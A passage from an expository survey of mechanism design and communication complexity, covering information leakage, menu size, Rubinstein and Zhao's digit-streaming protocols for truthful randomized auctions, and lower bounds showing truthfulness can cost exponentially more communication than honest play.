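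If Alice announced 4 instead of 3, she would also win when Bob's value is between 3 and 4. This happens with probability 1/5, and Bob's value then averages 3.50. Her average payment would rise by 3.50/5, from 0.90 to 1.60, which is exactly what Bob would lose on average. She would gain from the extra wins only if her own value is above 3.50.

This result eliminates the overhead in all the rules with hard payments discussed earlier. It also covers every rule that maximizes welfare, including those that give some participants' values more weight than others'. Fadel and Segal add that the payments can be chosen to sum to zero, so the mechanism needs no outside money.

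### When messages leak

Hiding information works only if the designer controls who learns what. *Mechanism Design with Information Leakage* (Häfner, Pycia and Zeng, 2025) studies mechanisms in which some participants may see others' supposedly simultaneous moves before making their own. Eavesdroppers in online auctions and fast traders on blockchains can do this. In an auction where the winner pays their own bid, for example, bidders usually bid less than their values. Someone who sees a rival's bid can therefore beat it even if the rival values the object more.

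Häfner and colleagues call an equilibrium "leakage-proof" if nobody uses leaked information. They prove that a mechanism gives participants the same expected payoffs under every pattern of leaks if and only if it has a leakage-proof equilibrium with those payoffs, once one removes the parts of the game that equilibrium play never reaches. Ex-post truthful equilibria without randomization are always leakage-proof. Other Bayesian mechanisms may have leakage-proof equilibria if participants move in a suitable order. For instance, the designer of a descending-price auction can let only one bidder act at a time, so that there are no simultaneous moves to leak.

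The order also matters for the Expert and the Manager. If both submit sealed reports at the same time and the Manager's report leaks, the Expert can submit a report that pairs the Manager's goal with the Expert's own favorite action. If the Expert reports the full mapping first, the Manager has not yet sent a message about the goal that could leak. The Expert could still cheat after learning the goal in some other way, such as by seeing the broken machine.

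### The question of precision

The proof for the Expert and the Manager depends on values having unlimited precision. If the Expert's values were all multiples of 0.1, a finite number of bits could identify them exactly, and the argument about regions and slices would no longer apply. *The Randomized Communication Complexity of Randomized Auctions* (Rubinstein and Zhao, 2021) calls Fadel and Segal's examples of exponential overhead "very brittle" for this reason.

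Fadel and Segal ended their paper by asking whether the overhead would be substantially lower if values had a given finite precision. They regarded this as equivalent to asking what happens if participants need to be only approximately truthful, so that a mechanism may leave them small gains from lying. The question was open until Rubinstein and Zhao answered no, using an auction that maximizes revenue.

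## How few bits a truthful randomized auction needs

In Rubinstein and Zhao's auction, a seller offers m items to a single bidder, Alice. The seller knows the probability distribution of her values but not the values themselves. The items are worth nothing to the seller, who wants to maximize average revenue. The seller has no private information, so only Alice can gain by lying.

Myerson showed that a seller selling a single item to Alice earns the most on average by naming a price. If her value for the item is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, the best price is 5, which brings in 2.50 on average. Alice needs one bit to accept or refuse. With several items, the seller may have to offer lottery tickets to earn the most, and Alice may need infinitely many bits to say exactly which ticket she wants.

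### Lottery tickets and menu size

In a small example from Hart and Reny's *Maximal revenue with multiple goods* (2015), an apple and a pear are for sale, and Alice is equally likely to be any of three types. The first values the apple at 1 and the pear at 0, the second values the apple at 0 and the pear at 2, and the third values each fruit at 3.

Without lotteries, the seller can charge 1 for the apple, 2 for the pear and 4 for both, which brings in 7/3 on average. The price for both cannot be higher, because the third type would then buy only the apple and gain 2. If the seller replaces the apple with a ticket that costs 0.50 and wins the apple half the time, the third type would gain 1.50 − 0.50 = 1 from the ticket, which is no more than she would gain from the pear. The seller can therefore charge 5 for both. The first type pays 0.50 less than before and the third pays 1 more, so average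 revenue rises to 2.50. Hart and Reny prove that no other truthful mechanism earns as much.

No other bidder affects Alice's menu, so the menu describes the whole auction. Each entry lists a winning probability for each item and a price. Hart and Nisan (2013), in *Selling Multiple Correlated Goods*, call the number of entries the *menu size*, not counting the option to get nothing and pay nothing, which is always available. The menu with the ticket has size three. Hart and Nisan acknowledge that menu size is a crude measure of complexity, because a long menu can have a short description. If a seller offers 20 items separately, 20 prices are enough to describe the auction, but its menu has 1,048,575 entries, one for each nonempty bundle.

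Menu size nevertheless limits revenue. A menu with k entries can earn at most k times as much as the best single offer. Hart and Nisan show that when the values of two items are correlated, no fixed menu size guarantees any positive fraction of the highest revenue, even if all values lie between 0 and 1.

Short menus do much better when Alice's values are independent and additive. Giannakopoulos and Hahn (2026), in *On the Power of Determinism in Multi-Item Auctions*, prove that the seller can always earn at least 40% of the highest revenue by selling the items either separately or as one bundle, whichever earns more. They also construct a case where this earns only about 46%, so the seller needs a more elaborate menu to guarantee more than that.

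### Naming a menu entry

Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Nisan (2016), in *The Menu-Size Complexity of Revenue Approximation*, connect menu size to communication. If the protocol itself uses no randomness, Alice and the seller must agree on a menu entry, and the seller can run the lottery afterwards. This takes log₂ of the menu size in bits, rounded up, counting "nothing for nothing" as an entry if Alice might choose it. Alice can achieve this by naming her entry, and no protocol can use fewer bits because each entry needs its own leaf in the protocol tree. Messages from the seller would not help, since Alice could predict them.

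Naming an entry is also truthful, because Alice picks the one she likes best. So for a given truthful auction, truthfulness adds no communication as long as the protocol is deterministic.

Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Nisan also prove that, with independent additive values, a finite menu can earn any fraction of the highest revenue short of 100%. For the menu to earn at least a fraction 1 − ε of that revenue, Alice needs to send at most O(m log(m/ε)) bits. For it to come within a fraction 1/m of the highest revenue, she may need to send Ω(m) bits. They left open whether O(log m) bits are enough for every fixed ε, and disagreed about the likely answer.

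The exact optimum can be out of reach for any finite menu, even with two independent items. Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos (2014), in *Strong Duality for a Multiple-Good Monopolist*, work out the best auction when both values follow the Beta(1,2) distribution. This distribution has density 2(1 − x) between 0 and 1, so low values are more likely than high ones. Depending on her values, Alice does one of three things under the best auction:

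- She buys nothing.
- She buys both items for about 0.5535.
- She gets her favorite item for certain and the other with a probability between 0.125 and 0.155, for less than 0.5535.

In the third case, both the probability and the price vary continuously with Alice's values. The menu therefore has uncountably many entries, and she would have to send an infinite string of bits to specify her entry.

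A seller who accepts a small loss does not face this problem. For two items with values between 0 and 1, the number of bits needed to come within ε of the highest revenue is proportional to log(1/ε). Hart and Nisan proved the upper bound, and Gonczarowski proved the lower bound in *Bounding the Menu-Size of Approximately Optimal Auctions via Optimal-Transport Duality* (2017).

### Letting the protocol toss coins

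A buyer does not have to name the exact winning probability of the lottery ticket she wants, as long as she wins with that probability. Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Nisan use this idea to run any truthful auction of a single item with one bit. Suppose Alice should win with probability 1/3 if her value is between 4 and 7, and for certain if it is higher. The seller draws a price, which is 4 with probability 1/3 and 7 with probability 2/3, and Alice accepts or refuses. Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Nisan did not know how much communication such a protocol needs with several items.

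Rubinstein and Zhao studied this question, requiring the protocol to be truthful. Their *auction protocol* is a protocol tree, possibly infinite. Alice chooses the branch at some nodes, and a coin toss with known probabilities determines it at the others. Each leaf specifies which items Alice gets and how much she pays.

The protocol must be truthful in expectation and end with probability 1 whatever Alice does. She must also have a way to take part without getting or paying anything on average. Such a protocol is Bayesian truthful in Fadel and Segal's sense if we treat the coin tosses as the type of a second participant who doesn't care about the outcome. But Alice only has to trust the coin tosses and needs no beliefs about anyone else's values or behavior.

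Communication is measured by the average number of bits over the coin tosses, for the type that needs the most.

### Streaming the digits of a probability

Suppose Alice should win an item with probability p. The seller can draw a secret random number τ between 0 and 1 and let her win if p is greater than τ. Alice sends the binary digits of p one at a time, and the seller stops her at the first digit that differs from the corresponding digit of τ, since that digit determines which number is larger.

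For example, 1/3 is 0.010101… in binary. If τ begins 0.011, the first two digits agree and the third does not. Since τ is larger, Alice loses after sending three bits. Each digit of τ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the protocol stops after each bit with probability 1/2. Alice sends

1 · ½ + 2 · ¼ + 3 · ⅛ + … = 2

bits on average, even though p has infinitely many digits. She wins if the first difference comes at a place where p has a 1. For 1/3, these are the even places, and the probability is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3.

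The price can also have infinitely many digits, so Rubinstein and Zhao turn it into a lottery too. Let U be an upper bound on what Alice's bundle could be worth to her. Instead of a price P, she pays U with probability P/U and otherwise nothing, so her average payment is still P. She streams the digits of P/U alongside those of her winning probability, and the seller compares both with the same τ.

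Suppose a painting is for sale and nobody values it at more than 900 dollars. Alice values it at 600 dollars, and her favorite entry on a long menu is a 2/3 chance of winning for an average payment of 300 dollars. Her average gain is 2/3 × 600 − 300 = 100 dollars. The seller of a single painting would do at least as well with a fixed price, but this example keeps the binary digits simple. Alice should win with probability 2/3 (0.101010… in binary) and pay 900 dollars with probability 1/3 (0.010101…).

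In the first round, Alice sends a 1 for winning and a 0 for paying. The first digit of τ agrees with one of these and differs from the other, so either winning or paying is still undecided and the protocol continues. In the second round, she sends a 0 for winning and a 1 for paying. The first two digits of τ give four equally likely cases.

| First two digits of τ | Does Alice win? | Does she pay 900 dollars? | Next step |
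|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | Yes | Yes | Stop |
| 01 | Yes | Still open | Continue |
| 10 | Still open | No | Continue |
| 11 | No | No | Stop |

Each later round settles the open question with probability 1/2. On average, the protocol therefore takes three rounds and Alice sends six bits. She wins and pays 900 dollars if τ is below 1/3, wins for free if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and neither wins nor pays if it is above 2/3.

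Rubinstein and Zhao illustrate the protocol with the fractions swapped, using 1/3 for winning and 2/3 for paying. The digits and stopping times are the same, with the two roles exchanged. But no buyer in this example would accept that offer, because she would pay 600 dollars on average for a chance worth at most 300 dollars.

### Why Alice has no reason to lie

Alice never sees τ. She learns only whether the protocol continues, and after each of her messages it can continue in only one way, so she cannot choose different digits for different values of τ. Whatever her strategy, she could therefore write down an infinite sequence of digits before the protocol starts.

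If these digits give a winning probability w and a payment probability q, Alice wins with probability w and pays 900 dollars with probability q. The protocol accepts only digits that fit some entry on the menu, and it fills in a digit itself when only one is possible. Every strategy therefore gives her, on average, what some menu entry would have given her. Since the original menu contains her favorite entry, she does best to stream its digits.

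If the protocol continues, Alice learns that the digits of τ so far match those of at least one of her numbers, but she has already sent these digits. If a later change could improve her average gain when the protocol reaches that point, it would also improve her average gain from the start, and her favorite entry would not have been the best one.

The value of τ must stay secret. If Alice knew that τ began with a 0, she would know that any entry with a winning probability of at least 1/2 was certain to win, and she might switch to a cheaper one.

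### More items and richer valuations

With m items and additive values, Alice streams m + 1 numbers in parallel, which are her probability of winning each item and her probability of paying U. The seller compares all of them with the same τ and stops when every comparison is settled. Sharing τ makes the outcomes for different items dependent, but this doesn't change Alice's expected utility because her values are additive.

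After r rounds, each comparison is still open with probability 2⁻ʳ, so the probability that at least one is open is at most (m + 1)/2ʳ. This bound drops below 1 after about log₂(m + 1) rounds and then halves each round. The average number of rounds is therefore at most log₂(m + 1) + 2, which is exactly three for a single item with the probabilities in the example. Alice sends m + 1 bits per round, so she sends O(m log m) bits on average. For 1,000 items, that is at most about 12,000 bits, even if the menu is infinite.

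When values are not additive, the protocol needs the probability of each bundle, not just of each item. If Alice has a 50% chance of getting a left shoe and a 50% chance of getting the right one, it matters whether she gets them together. Rubinstein and Zhao therefore divide the interval from 0 to 1 into one piece for each bundle the auction might allocate, including the empty one, and make each piece as long as the probability of getting that bundle. Alice streams the boundaries between the pieces, and the protocol stops once the seller knows which piece contains τ and whether Alice has to pay.

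For example, suppose a guest wants one hotel room and should get the first room with probability 0.5, the second with probability 0.3 and neither with probability 0.2. The boundaries are 0.5 and 0.8, so if τ is 0.6, the guest gets the second room.

With B possible bundles, this protocol takes O(B log B) bits. A unit-demand buyer needs at most one item, so B is at most m + 1 and the bound is again O(m log m). With general valuations, B can be as large as 2ᵐ, so the bound becomes O(2ᵐ · m). For 20 items, the same calculation as before gives an average of at most about 134 bits for an additive buyer and about 23 million for a buyer with general valuations.

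These protocols reproduce the average allocation and payment of any truthful auction for a single buyer, including the one with the highest revenue. They work even when values are correlated, and the general protocol also works when adding items to a bundle lowers its value.

### Polylogarithmic communication for a small loss in revenue

Far fewer bits suffice for a unit-demand buyer with independent values if the seller gives up a small fraction ε of the revenue. Rubinstein and Zhao build on a result by Kothari and colleagues (2019), who found nearly optimal menus that are highly symmetric. The items fall into groups, and permuting the probabilities of items within a group turns any menu entry into one that is also on the menu at the same price. The probabilities take only O(log m) different values.

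Alice first names a class of entries that differ only by such exchanges. The class fixes the price and the list of probabilities in each group, but not which item gets which probability. A coin toss then picks a group, and the protocol repeatedly halves it. Each time, Alice says how many items in the first half should get each probability, and another toss picks one of the halves. When one item is left, she gets it and pays the price.

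Suppose a group has four items and the probabilities on the list are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Alice wants the first item with probability 1/2 and the second with probability 1/8, so she assigns these two probabilities to the first half of the group. The first toss picks that half with probability 5/8. If it does, she assigns 1/2 to the first item, and the next toss picks that item with probability 4/5. She therefore gets the first item with probability 5/8 · 4/5 = 1/2. When the first toss picks this half, she never has to say how 1/4 and 1/8 are divided between the third and fourth items.

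Whatever Alice does in the halving stage, she ends up with some arrangement of the same probabilities at the same price, and every such arrangement is already on the menu, so she cannot gain by lying. There are O(log m) halvings, and each takes O(log² m) bits. Naming the class of entries takes polylog(m) bits (at most a fixed power of log m), so the whole protocol also takes polylog(m) bits.

| Buyer's values | Average communication | Revenue |
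|---|---|---|
| Additive | O(m log m) bits | Highest possible |
| Unit-demand | O(m log m) bits | Highest possible |
| General | O(2ᵐ · m) bits | Highest possible |
| Unit-demand and independent | polylog(m) bits | At least a fraction 1 − ε of the highest |

Rubinstein and Zhao also prove lower bounds, which for correlated unit-demand values and for general valuations nearly match these figures.

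### Fewer than two bits for the Beta example

Rubinstein and Zhao designed a protocol for the two Beta(1,2) items in which Alice sends fewer than two bits on average, although naming her menu entry would take infinitely many. Selling each item at a fixed price would require two bits from her, one per item.

Alice first says whether she wants nothing, both items, or her favorite item with a chance of the other. In the last case, her chance of getting the second item is always between 0.125 and 0.155, so most values of τ immediately determine whether she gets it. If τ is below 0.125, she gets both items and sends nothing more, except when τ is extremely small. If τ is above 0.155, she gets only her favorite and uses one bit to name it. She has to stream digits only if τ falls in between, which happens with probability 0.03. Streaming takes about three bits on average, including the one that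 names her favorite. This part of the protocol therefore takes about 0.845 · 1 + 0.03 · 3 = 0.935 bits.

The payment adds very little to this average. Alice's price is below 1, so she pays U with a probability below 1/U, and the seller needs to know that probability only when τ is below 1/U. The protocol hides from Alice whether τ is below 1/U or between 0.125 and 0.155. She streams digits for the second item and occasionally inserts one for the payment, without knowing which digits matter.

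Alice's first answer can be that she wants nothing, that she wants both items, or that neither is true. One of these answers can have a one-bit code, and the other two need two bits each. The protocol chooses at random which answer gets the short code, picking the third with probability 0.98 and each of the others with probability 0.01. Alice then sends 1.99 bits on average if she wants nothing or both items. Otherwise, she sends on average 1.02 bits for the first answer and fewer than 0.94 after that, for a total below 1.96.

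This count includes only Alice's bits, not the coin tosses. It also depends on making the payment extremely rare and extremely large. For the second part to stay below 0.94 bits, U must exceed about 160,000, although each item is worth at most 1 to Alice.

### What the protocols assume

All these results assume that Alice is risk-neutral, meaning that she cares only about her average gain. In the painting example, she has a one-in-three chance of paying 900 dollars for something worth 600 to her. Rubinstein and Zhao show how to remove most of this risk. Before each coin toss, Alice reports how much she expects to gain after each possible result, and the protocol adjusts her payment so that her expected gain is the same either way. In the example, she would end up paying about 500 dollars if she wins and receiving about 100 if she loses, so she would gain about 100 in both cases.

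The adjustments average to zero, so a risk-neutral buyer has no reason to misreport. Alice never pays more than ε above the value of what she gets. If the original protocol takes C bits for a given series of coin tosses, the new one takes O(C log(U/ε) + C²). Unlike the other bounds, this one grows with U.

Alice must also trust that the coin tosses are random. A seller who could choose τ would always pick a number close to 0 to make Alice pay. Rubinstein and Zhao suggest relying on a seller whom auditors can check, a trusted intermediary, a public source of randomness or a cryptographic protocol for tossing coins. Cryptography always leaves a tiny chance that someone breaks it, so truthfulness would no longer be exact. Alice must not be able to predict the tosses either, so the protocol generates the digits of τ only as it needs them.

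The payment lottery requires an upper bound U on Alice's values. In the digit-streaming protocols for additive, unit-demand and general buyers, the number of bits does not depend on U. Rubinstein and Zhao prove that, for unbounded independent additive values, capping the values at a high enough level reduces a mechanism's revenue by only an arbitrarily small fraction, provided that revenue is finite.

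The bounds are averages, so a particular run can take longer. In the painting example, the protocol lasts more than ten rounds with probability 1/512. Alice could instead send the first ten digits of both numbers in one 20-bit message, and the seller would then need a second message in only one of every 512 auctions on average.

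## The revenue-maximizing auction with and without truthfulness

The digit-streaming protocol lets a unit-demand buyer take part in any truthful auction of m items by sending O(m log m) bits on average. Rubinstein and Zhao construct value distributions for which the revenue-maximizing auction takes Ω(m) bits if it has to be truthful, but exponentially fewer, O(log m), if the buyer can be assumed to follow instructions. For any constant fraction of the highest revenue, even 1%, there are also distributions for which a truthful auction needs Ω(m) bits to reach that fraction.

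The buyer's values in these auctions take only a constant number of bits to write down, so the overhead of Bayesian truthfulness can be exponential even when values have limited precision.

### A buyer with a hidden list

Suppose a picture agency sells 60,000 photographs, and Alice, a publisher, needs one for a book cover. Exactly 6,000 of them would suit her equally well, and she has no use for a second one. The agency knows that her list of suitable photographs is one of 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely lists, but not which one. A suitable photograph is worth 100, 200 or 400 dollars to her, depending on her list. The agency has a table of the value for each list, so if it knew Alice's list, it would also know the most she would pay.

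Any two of the lists have at most 1,200 photographs in common. Drawing lists at random shows that such lists exist. Two random lists share 600 photographs on average, and by the Chernoff bound, a standard estimate for random samples, they share more than 1,200 with probability at most e⁻²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁸⁷. Since 2¹⁰⁰ lists form only about 10⁶⁰ pairs, almost certainly no pair shares more than 1,200. For m photographs and lists of m/10, the same calculation allows 2 to the power m/600 lists, so the number of lists grows exponentially with m.

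Four sevenths of the lists are worth 100 dollars, two sevenths are worth 200 and one seventh is worth 400. Each value contributes the same amount to the total, because 4 · 100 = 2 · 200 = 1 · 400. This is a small version of what economists call an equal-revenue distribution. If the values were much further apart, the agency would earn nearly the same by charging any one of them as a fixed price, and it would earn only a small part of the total. In the example, the average value is 1,200/7, or about 171 dollars, and the best fixed price is 100 dollars, which every buyer accepts.

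### Two ways to earn the full value

The agency can earn much more by asking Alice for her list. She names it in 100 bits, and the agency picks a photograph from the list at random and charges her the list's value. If she is honest, she gets a suitable photograph and pays what it is worth to her. The agency then earns 171 dollars on average, and no auction that Alice is willing to join can earn more.

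This auction is truthful. If Alice names another list, at most 1,200 of its 6,000 photographs suit her, so her chance of getting a suitable one is at most 20%. That chance is worth at most 80 dollars to her, but she has to pay at least 100.

If Alice is honest, she can pick a suitable photograph at random in the agency's place. She names it in 16 bits and states her value in two more. The agency gives her that photograph and charges her the value she stated. Every photograph and price is as likely as before, but the protocol takes 18 bits instead of 100. In general, it takes about log₂ m bits plus a constant, while naming the list takes a number of bits proportional to m.

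A selfish Alice would name a suitable photograph and claim that her value is 100 dollars. If her value is really 400 dollars, she gains 300. The agency cannot detect the lie, because about a tenth of all possible lists contain the photograph she named, and more than half of those have a value of 100 dollars.

| Auction | Bits | Truthful? | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice names her list | 100 | Yes | 171 dollars |
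| Alice names a photograph and her value | 18 | No | 171 dollars if she is honest, 100 if she is selfish |
| Alice names a photograph and pays 100 dollars | 16 | Yes | 100 dollars |

Rubinstein and Zhou (2025), in *Quantum Communication Complexity of Classical Auctions*, explain why truthfulness can require more communication. In a truthful auction, the buyer chooses a probability distribution over outcomes, and the seller draws an outcome from it. Describing a distribution can take exponentially more bits than naming a single outcome. A buyer trusted to be honest can draw the outcome herself and send only that.

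The agency can't deter this lying with occasional checks. Suppose that after Alice names a photograph and a value, it asks for her whole list with probability 1% and fines her if the list doesn't match. She can answer with another list that contains the photograph and has a value of 100 dollars. Since she never committed to a list, no fine can punish her for switching. Rubinstein and Zhou note that the lower bounds for ordinary communication hold even if payments can be arbitrarily large.

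Checks do work if Alice can send quantum bits (qubits). She can encode all the probabilities in her chosen distribution using a number of qubits proportional to log m. The seller usually measures the qubits, which produces one random outcome. Occasionally the seller instead asks for a full description of the distribution and tests whether the qubits match it. A buyer who lies may have only a tiny chance of failing this test, so the fine has to be enormous. Rubinstein and Zhou prove that some such trade-off is unavoidable. If values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, then for a constant fraction of the revenue, the average number of qubits times the largest payment must be at least proportional to m. Honest buyers never pay the fine, but they may need to put up a large deposit to take part.

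### Short protocols for every optimal auction

The photograph auction has an especially simple short protocol, but Rubinstein and Zhao show that an honest buyer can save communication in any truthful auction. The short protocol announces the digits of the random number τ one at a time, whereas digit streaming keeps τ secret. After each digit, Alice says whether she can work out the result herself. Once she can, she names her bundle and says whether she has to pay.

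If the auction can allocate B different bundles, this takes O(log B) bits on average, which is O(log m) for a unit-demand buyer and O(m) for a buyer with general valuations. With 20 items and general valuations, the average is at most about 65 bits, compared with the 23 million calculated earlier for the truthful protocol.

Announcing τ gives Alice a reason to change her mind. Suppose one painting is for sale, and Alice may choose any probability q of winning it in exchange for paying $300 with probability q². If she values the painting at $400, her average gain is 400q − 300q² dollars, which is highest when q is 2/3. She then wins if τ is below 2/3 and pays if τ is below 4/9.

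Now suppose she hears that the first binary digit of τ is 0, so τ is below 1/2. She is certain to win and pays with probability 8/9. If she acts as if she had chosen q = 1/2, she is still certain to win, but she pays only if τ is below 1/4, which now has probability 1/2. Her average payment falls from 267 to 150 dollars.

### Why the earlier results do not settle the question

Fadel and Segal proved that a rule with ex-post truthful payments has no Bayesian overhead, provided the designer is free to choose the payments. The gap in the photograph auction is consistent with this result because the goal there is revenue, so the payments are part of what the auction has to achieve. Giving Alice a suitable photograph maximizes welfare, and if that were the only goal, 16 bits would be enough, since the agency could let her take any photograph for a fixed price.

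Once the price is part of the rule, the rule is truthful only if Alice doesn't know the agency's random draw, so it is not ex-post truthful. Suppose the agency draws a number from 1 to 6,000 and gives Alice the photograph in that place on her list. If she knew the number was 17, she would report a value of 100 dollars and a list with a suitable photograph in 17th place.

The number can also be treated as the agency's type, which turns the auction into a deterministic rule of the kind that Fadel and Segal study. Honest participants then need 31 bits, 13 for the agency to announce its number and 18 for Alice to reply with the photograph and her value. The agency's number plays the same role as the Manager's goal in Fadel and Segal's example. Anyone who hears it can tailor a lie to it, so Alice has to reveal her information first.

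Rubinstein and Zhao point out that the usual proof method, a reduction from a hard problem such as Disjointness, cannot work here. The short protocol already produces the right items and payments with the right probabilities. If the answer to a hard problem could be read off these outputs, honest participants could solve that problem with O(log m) bits, which is impossible. The method worked for Dobzinski and Ron's three-party rule because the short protocol there did not compute the payments. The short protocol for the revenue-maximizing auction does compute them, so a proof has to consider Alice's incentives while the protocol is running.

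### What a selfish buyer's bits can express

An honest buyer can use one bit to answer any yes-or-no question about her type, such as whether an even number of the first hundred photographs suit her. A selfish buyer sends whichever bit gives her the higher expected gain.

Suppose Alice has one bit left to send. A 0 gives her a 50% chance of an apple for 1 dollar, and a 1 gives her a 50% chance of a pear for 2 dollars. If she values the apple at a and the pear at b, she sends a 0 when a/2 − 1 is greater than b/2 − 2, or equivalently when b − a is less than 2. On a chart with a on one axis and b on the other, a straight line separates the types that send a 0 from those that send a 1. With more items, the line becomes a flat surface in higher dimensions, and the types on one side of it form a *halfspace*.

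Rubinstein and Zhao say the main new idea in their lower bound is that each bit in a truthful protocol can only divide the buyer's types into halfspaces. This is exactly right for the last bit, but an earlier bit may affect which choices Alice has later, and the boundary can then consist of several flat pieces instead of one. The rest of the proof needs only a weaker fact. Once the protocol tree is fixed, including its coin-toss probabilities and the items and payments at its leaves, it works like a fixed menu, and Alice's valuation determines every bit she sends, apart from ties.

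### One protocol cannot suit many distributions

The next step is to vary the agency's table of values while keeping the possible lists the same. Each table assigns the values of 100, 200 and 400 dollars to the lists differently, and each defines a different distribution of Alice's types. The agency knows the table, so it can use a different protocol tree for each one. Rubinstein and Zhao show that it has to do so for nearly every table.

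Because the tables are chosen at random, in any large enough group of them, and for nearly every list, about four sevenths of the tables assign that list a value of 100 dollars, two sevenths assign it 200 and one seventh assigns it 400. Suppose that seven tables fit these proportions exactly and that the agency uses the same tree for all seven. Buyers with the same list then want the same photographs and face the same choices, and differ only in how much a suitable photograph is worth to them.

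Let a₁, a₂ and a₄ be the probabilities that buyers with values of 100, 200 and 400 dollars get a suitable photograph, and let q₁, q₂ and q₄ be their average payments. The buyer with the lowest value must be willing to take part, so q₁ is at most 100a₁. The others must not gain by imitating the buyer with the next lower value:

200a₁ − q₁ ≤ 200a₂ − q₂,

400a₂ − q₂ ≤ 400a₄ − q₄.

Together, these conditions limit what each buyer pays:

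q₁ ≤ 100a₁,

q₂ ≤ 200a₂ − 100a₁,

q₄ ≤ 400a₄ − 200a₂ − 100a₁.

The seven tables include four buyers of the first kind, two of the second and one of the third. Their total payment is

4q₁ + 2q₂ + q₄ ≤ 100a₁ + 200a₂ + 400a₄ ≤ 700.

An agency with a separate auction for each table could collect a total of 4 · 100 + 2 · 200 + 400 = 1,200 dollars. A shared tree therefore earns at most 7/12, or about 58%, of the highest revenue on average over the seven tables, so for at least one table it earns no more than that share. Charging everyone 100 dollars earns exactly 7/12.

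More values lower this limit. Suppose there are ℓ possible values, each equal to the next higher value multiplied by a factor r below 1, and all contribute equally to the total. Let uₜ be the average value that a buyer with the t-th highest value gets from the auction before paying qₜ, and let pₜ be the share of tables that assign this value. If the next higher type imitates type t + 1, she values what she gets at uₜ₊₁/r. The same two conditions as before then give

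qₜ ≤ uₜ − (1/r − 1)uₜ₊₁.

Adding these inequalities, each weighted by pₜ, cancels most terms because pₜ is r times pₜ₊₁. This leaves p₁u₁ + r(p₂u₂ + … + pₗuₗ), where the last term belongs to the lowest value. The first part is at most 1/ℓ of the total value, and the second is at most a fraction r of it. A shared tree therefore earns at most about a fraction r + 1/ℓ of the highest revenue, and this fraction can be made arbitrarily small.

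The property of the tables can fail for a small share of the lists, and Rubinstein and Zhao allow for the shared tree earning the full value from those lists. This adds little to the total if the share is small enough, because the highest value is only a constant multiple of the lowest.

*Menu-size Complexity and Revenue Continuity of Buy-many Mechanisms* (2020) had already used hidden sets and equal-revenue values in a similar proof, about auctions in which the buyer may purchase several menu entries. The proof relies on the fact that when a buyer always wants the same set, no menu earns more on average than the best fixed price. The paper concludes that some distributions require a menu whose description is exponentially long in the fourth root of m, even if the seller accepts losing a factor proportional to log m in revenue. But a menu with a long description does not necessarily require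 much communication between buyer and seller, so this result alone does not give a lower bound on communication.

### Too few short protocols

Since each tree works for only a few tables, the agency needs nearly as many trees as there are tables. The last step is to show that there are too few short trees.

Some branches of a tree may be very long even if the average number of bits, k, is small, so Rubinstein and Zhao first cut the tree. A run of the protocol exceeds 100k bits with probability at most 1%, so stopping it there loses the buyer at most 1% of the highest possible value. They also cut every part that each buyer has at most a tiny chance of reaching, which removes all extremely large payments. At each cut, Alice gets nothing and pays the lowest average amount she could have paid by continuing. The new tree is still nearly truthful and earns almost as much as before, which is enough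 because the revenue argument also works if Alice can gain slightly by lying.

For the same reason, we can round all probabilities and payments in the tree to multiples of 4⁻ᵐ. A tree of depth k has at most 2ᵏ leaves, and writing down the items and the payment at each leaf takes O(m) bits. Each coin-toss probability also takes O(m) bits, so describing the whole tree takes O(m · 2ᵏ) bits.

In the photograph auction, a tree of depth 50 takes at most about 2⁶⁹ bits to describe, but identifying one table from the family takes a number of bits proportional to the number of lists, which is 2¹⁰⁰. In general, there are 2 to the power Ω(m) lists, so the depth k must be at least proportional to m. Otherwise, most of the tables would have no suitable tree.

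The lower bound also holds on average over Alice's possible lists, so a protocol cannot avoid it by being short for most lists and very long for a few. According to Rubinstein and Zhou, it holds even if the buyer can gain a small constant amount by lying. They compare the tables to a *list-decodable code*, in which even a badly garbled message is consistent with only a few original messages. Similarly, an auction that earns a lot of revenue is consistent with only a few tables.

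### Buyers who want bundles

When the buyer wants several items at once, bundles can take the place of photographs. There are exponentially many bundles, so the lower bound can become exponential in m.

For gross substitutes, Rubinstein and Zhao use valuations based on *matroids*. A matroid specifies which sets of items are independent, and the *rank* of a bundle is the size of its largest independent subset. For example, suppose the items are cables between cities, and a set of cables is independent if it contains no loop. The rank of a bundle is then the number of cables left after removing redundant ones. A valuation proportional to rank is gross substitutes.

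Balcan and Harvey had found a collection of matroids based on b bundles of m^(1/3) items each, where b can be nearly exponential in m^(1/3). For any selection of these bundles, some matroid in the collection gives the selected bundles full rank and all the others a much lower rank. Alice's list can therefore be any selection of bundles, and bundles not on it are worth little to her. An honest buyer can draw a bundle from her list and name it in about log₂ b bits, while the same argument as before shows that a truthful auction needs Ω(b). Rubinstein and Zhao state the resulting lower bound as 2^Ω(m^(1/3)). Gross substitutes are an easy case, however, when the goal is welfare instead of revenue.

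XOS valuations allow even more bundles, a number exponential in m itself. We can draw this many bundles at random, each containing the same small fraction of the m items, so that any two have few items in common. Alice's list is a selection of these bundles, and she values a set of items in proportion to the largest number of items it shares with any bundle on her list. This valuation is XOS because it is a maximum of additive valuations. The resulting lower bound is also exponential in m.

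| Buyer's values | Revenue | Truthful auction, lower bound | Truthful auction, upper bound | Honest buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-demand | Any constant fraction | Ω(m) | O(m log m) | O(log m) |
| Gross substitutes | Any constant fraction | 2^Ω(m^(1/3)) | O(2ᵐ · m) | O(m) |
| XOS | Any constant fraction | 2^Ω(m) | O(2ᵐ · m) | O(m) |
| XOS with independent items | More than 80% | 2^Ω(m) | O(2ᵐ · m) | O(m) |

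The table's upper bounds, both for truthful auctions and for honest buyers, are averages over coin tosses and hold for the full revenue. The bound for gross substitutes also applies to submodular valuations, which include gross substitutes.

### Independent items

In the first three rows of the table, the buyer's values for different items are correlated. For example, if the agency learned that a particular photograph suits Alice, it could rule out about nine tenths of the possible lists. The last row is about XOS buyers whose items are independent, meaning that each item's random characteristics are drawn independently of the others' and the value of a bundle depends only on the characteristics of the items in it.

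In Rubinstein and Zhao's example, all the randomness is in one special item. The other items form exponentially many bundles that barely overlap, each worth ½ on its own. The special item matches only some of these bundles, depending on its characteristics, and adds either 1 or ½ to the value of a bundle it matches. A buyer who gets the special item and a matching bundle therefore has a total value of 3/2 or 1. The two totals are equally common, so the average is 5/4.

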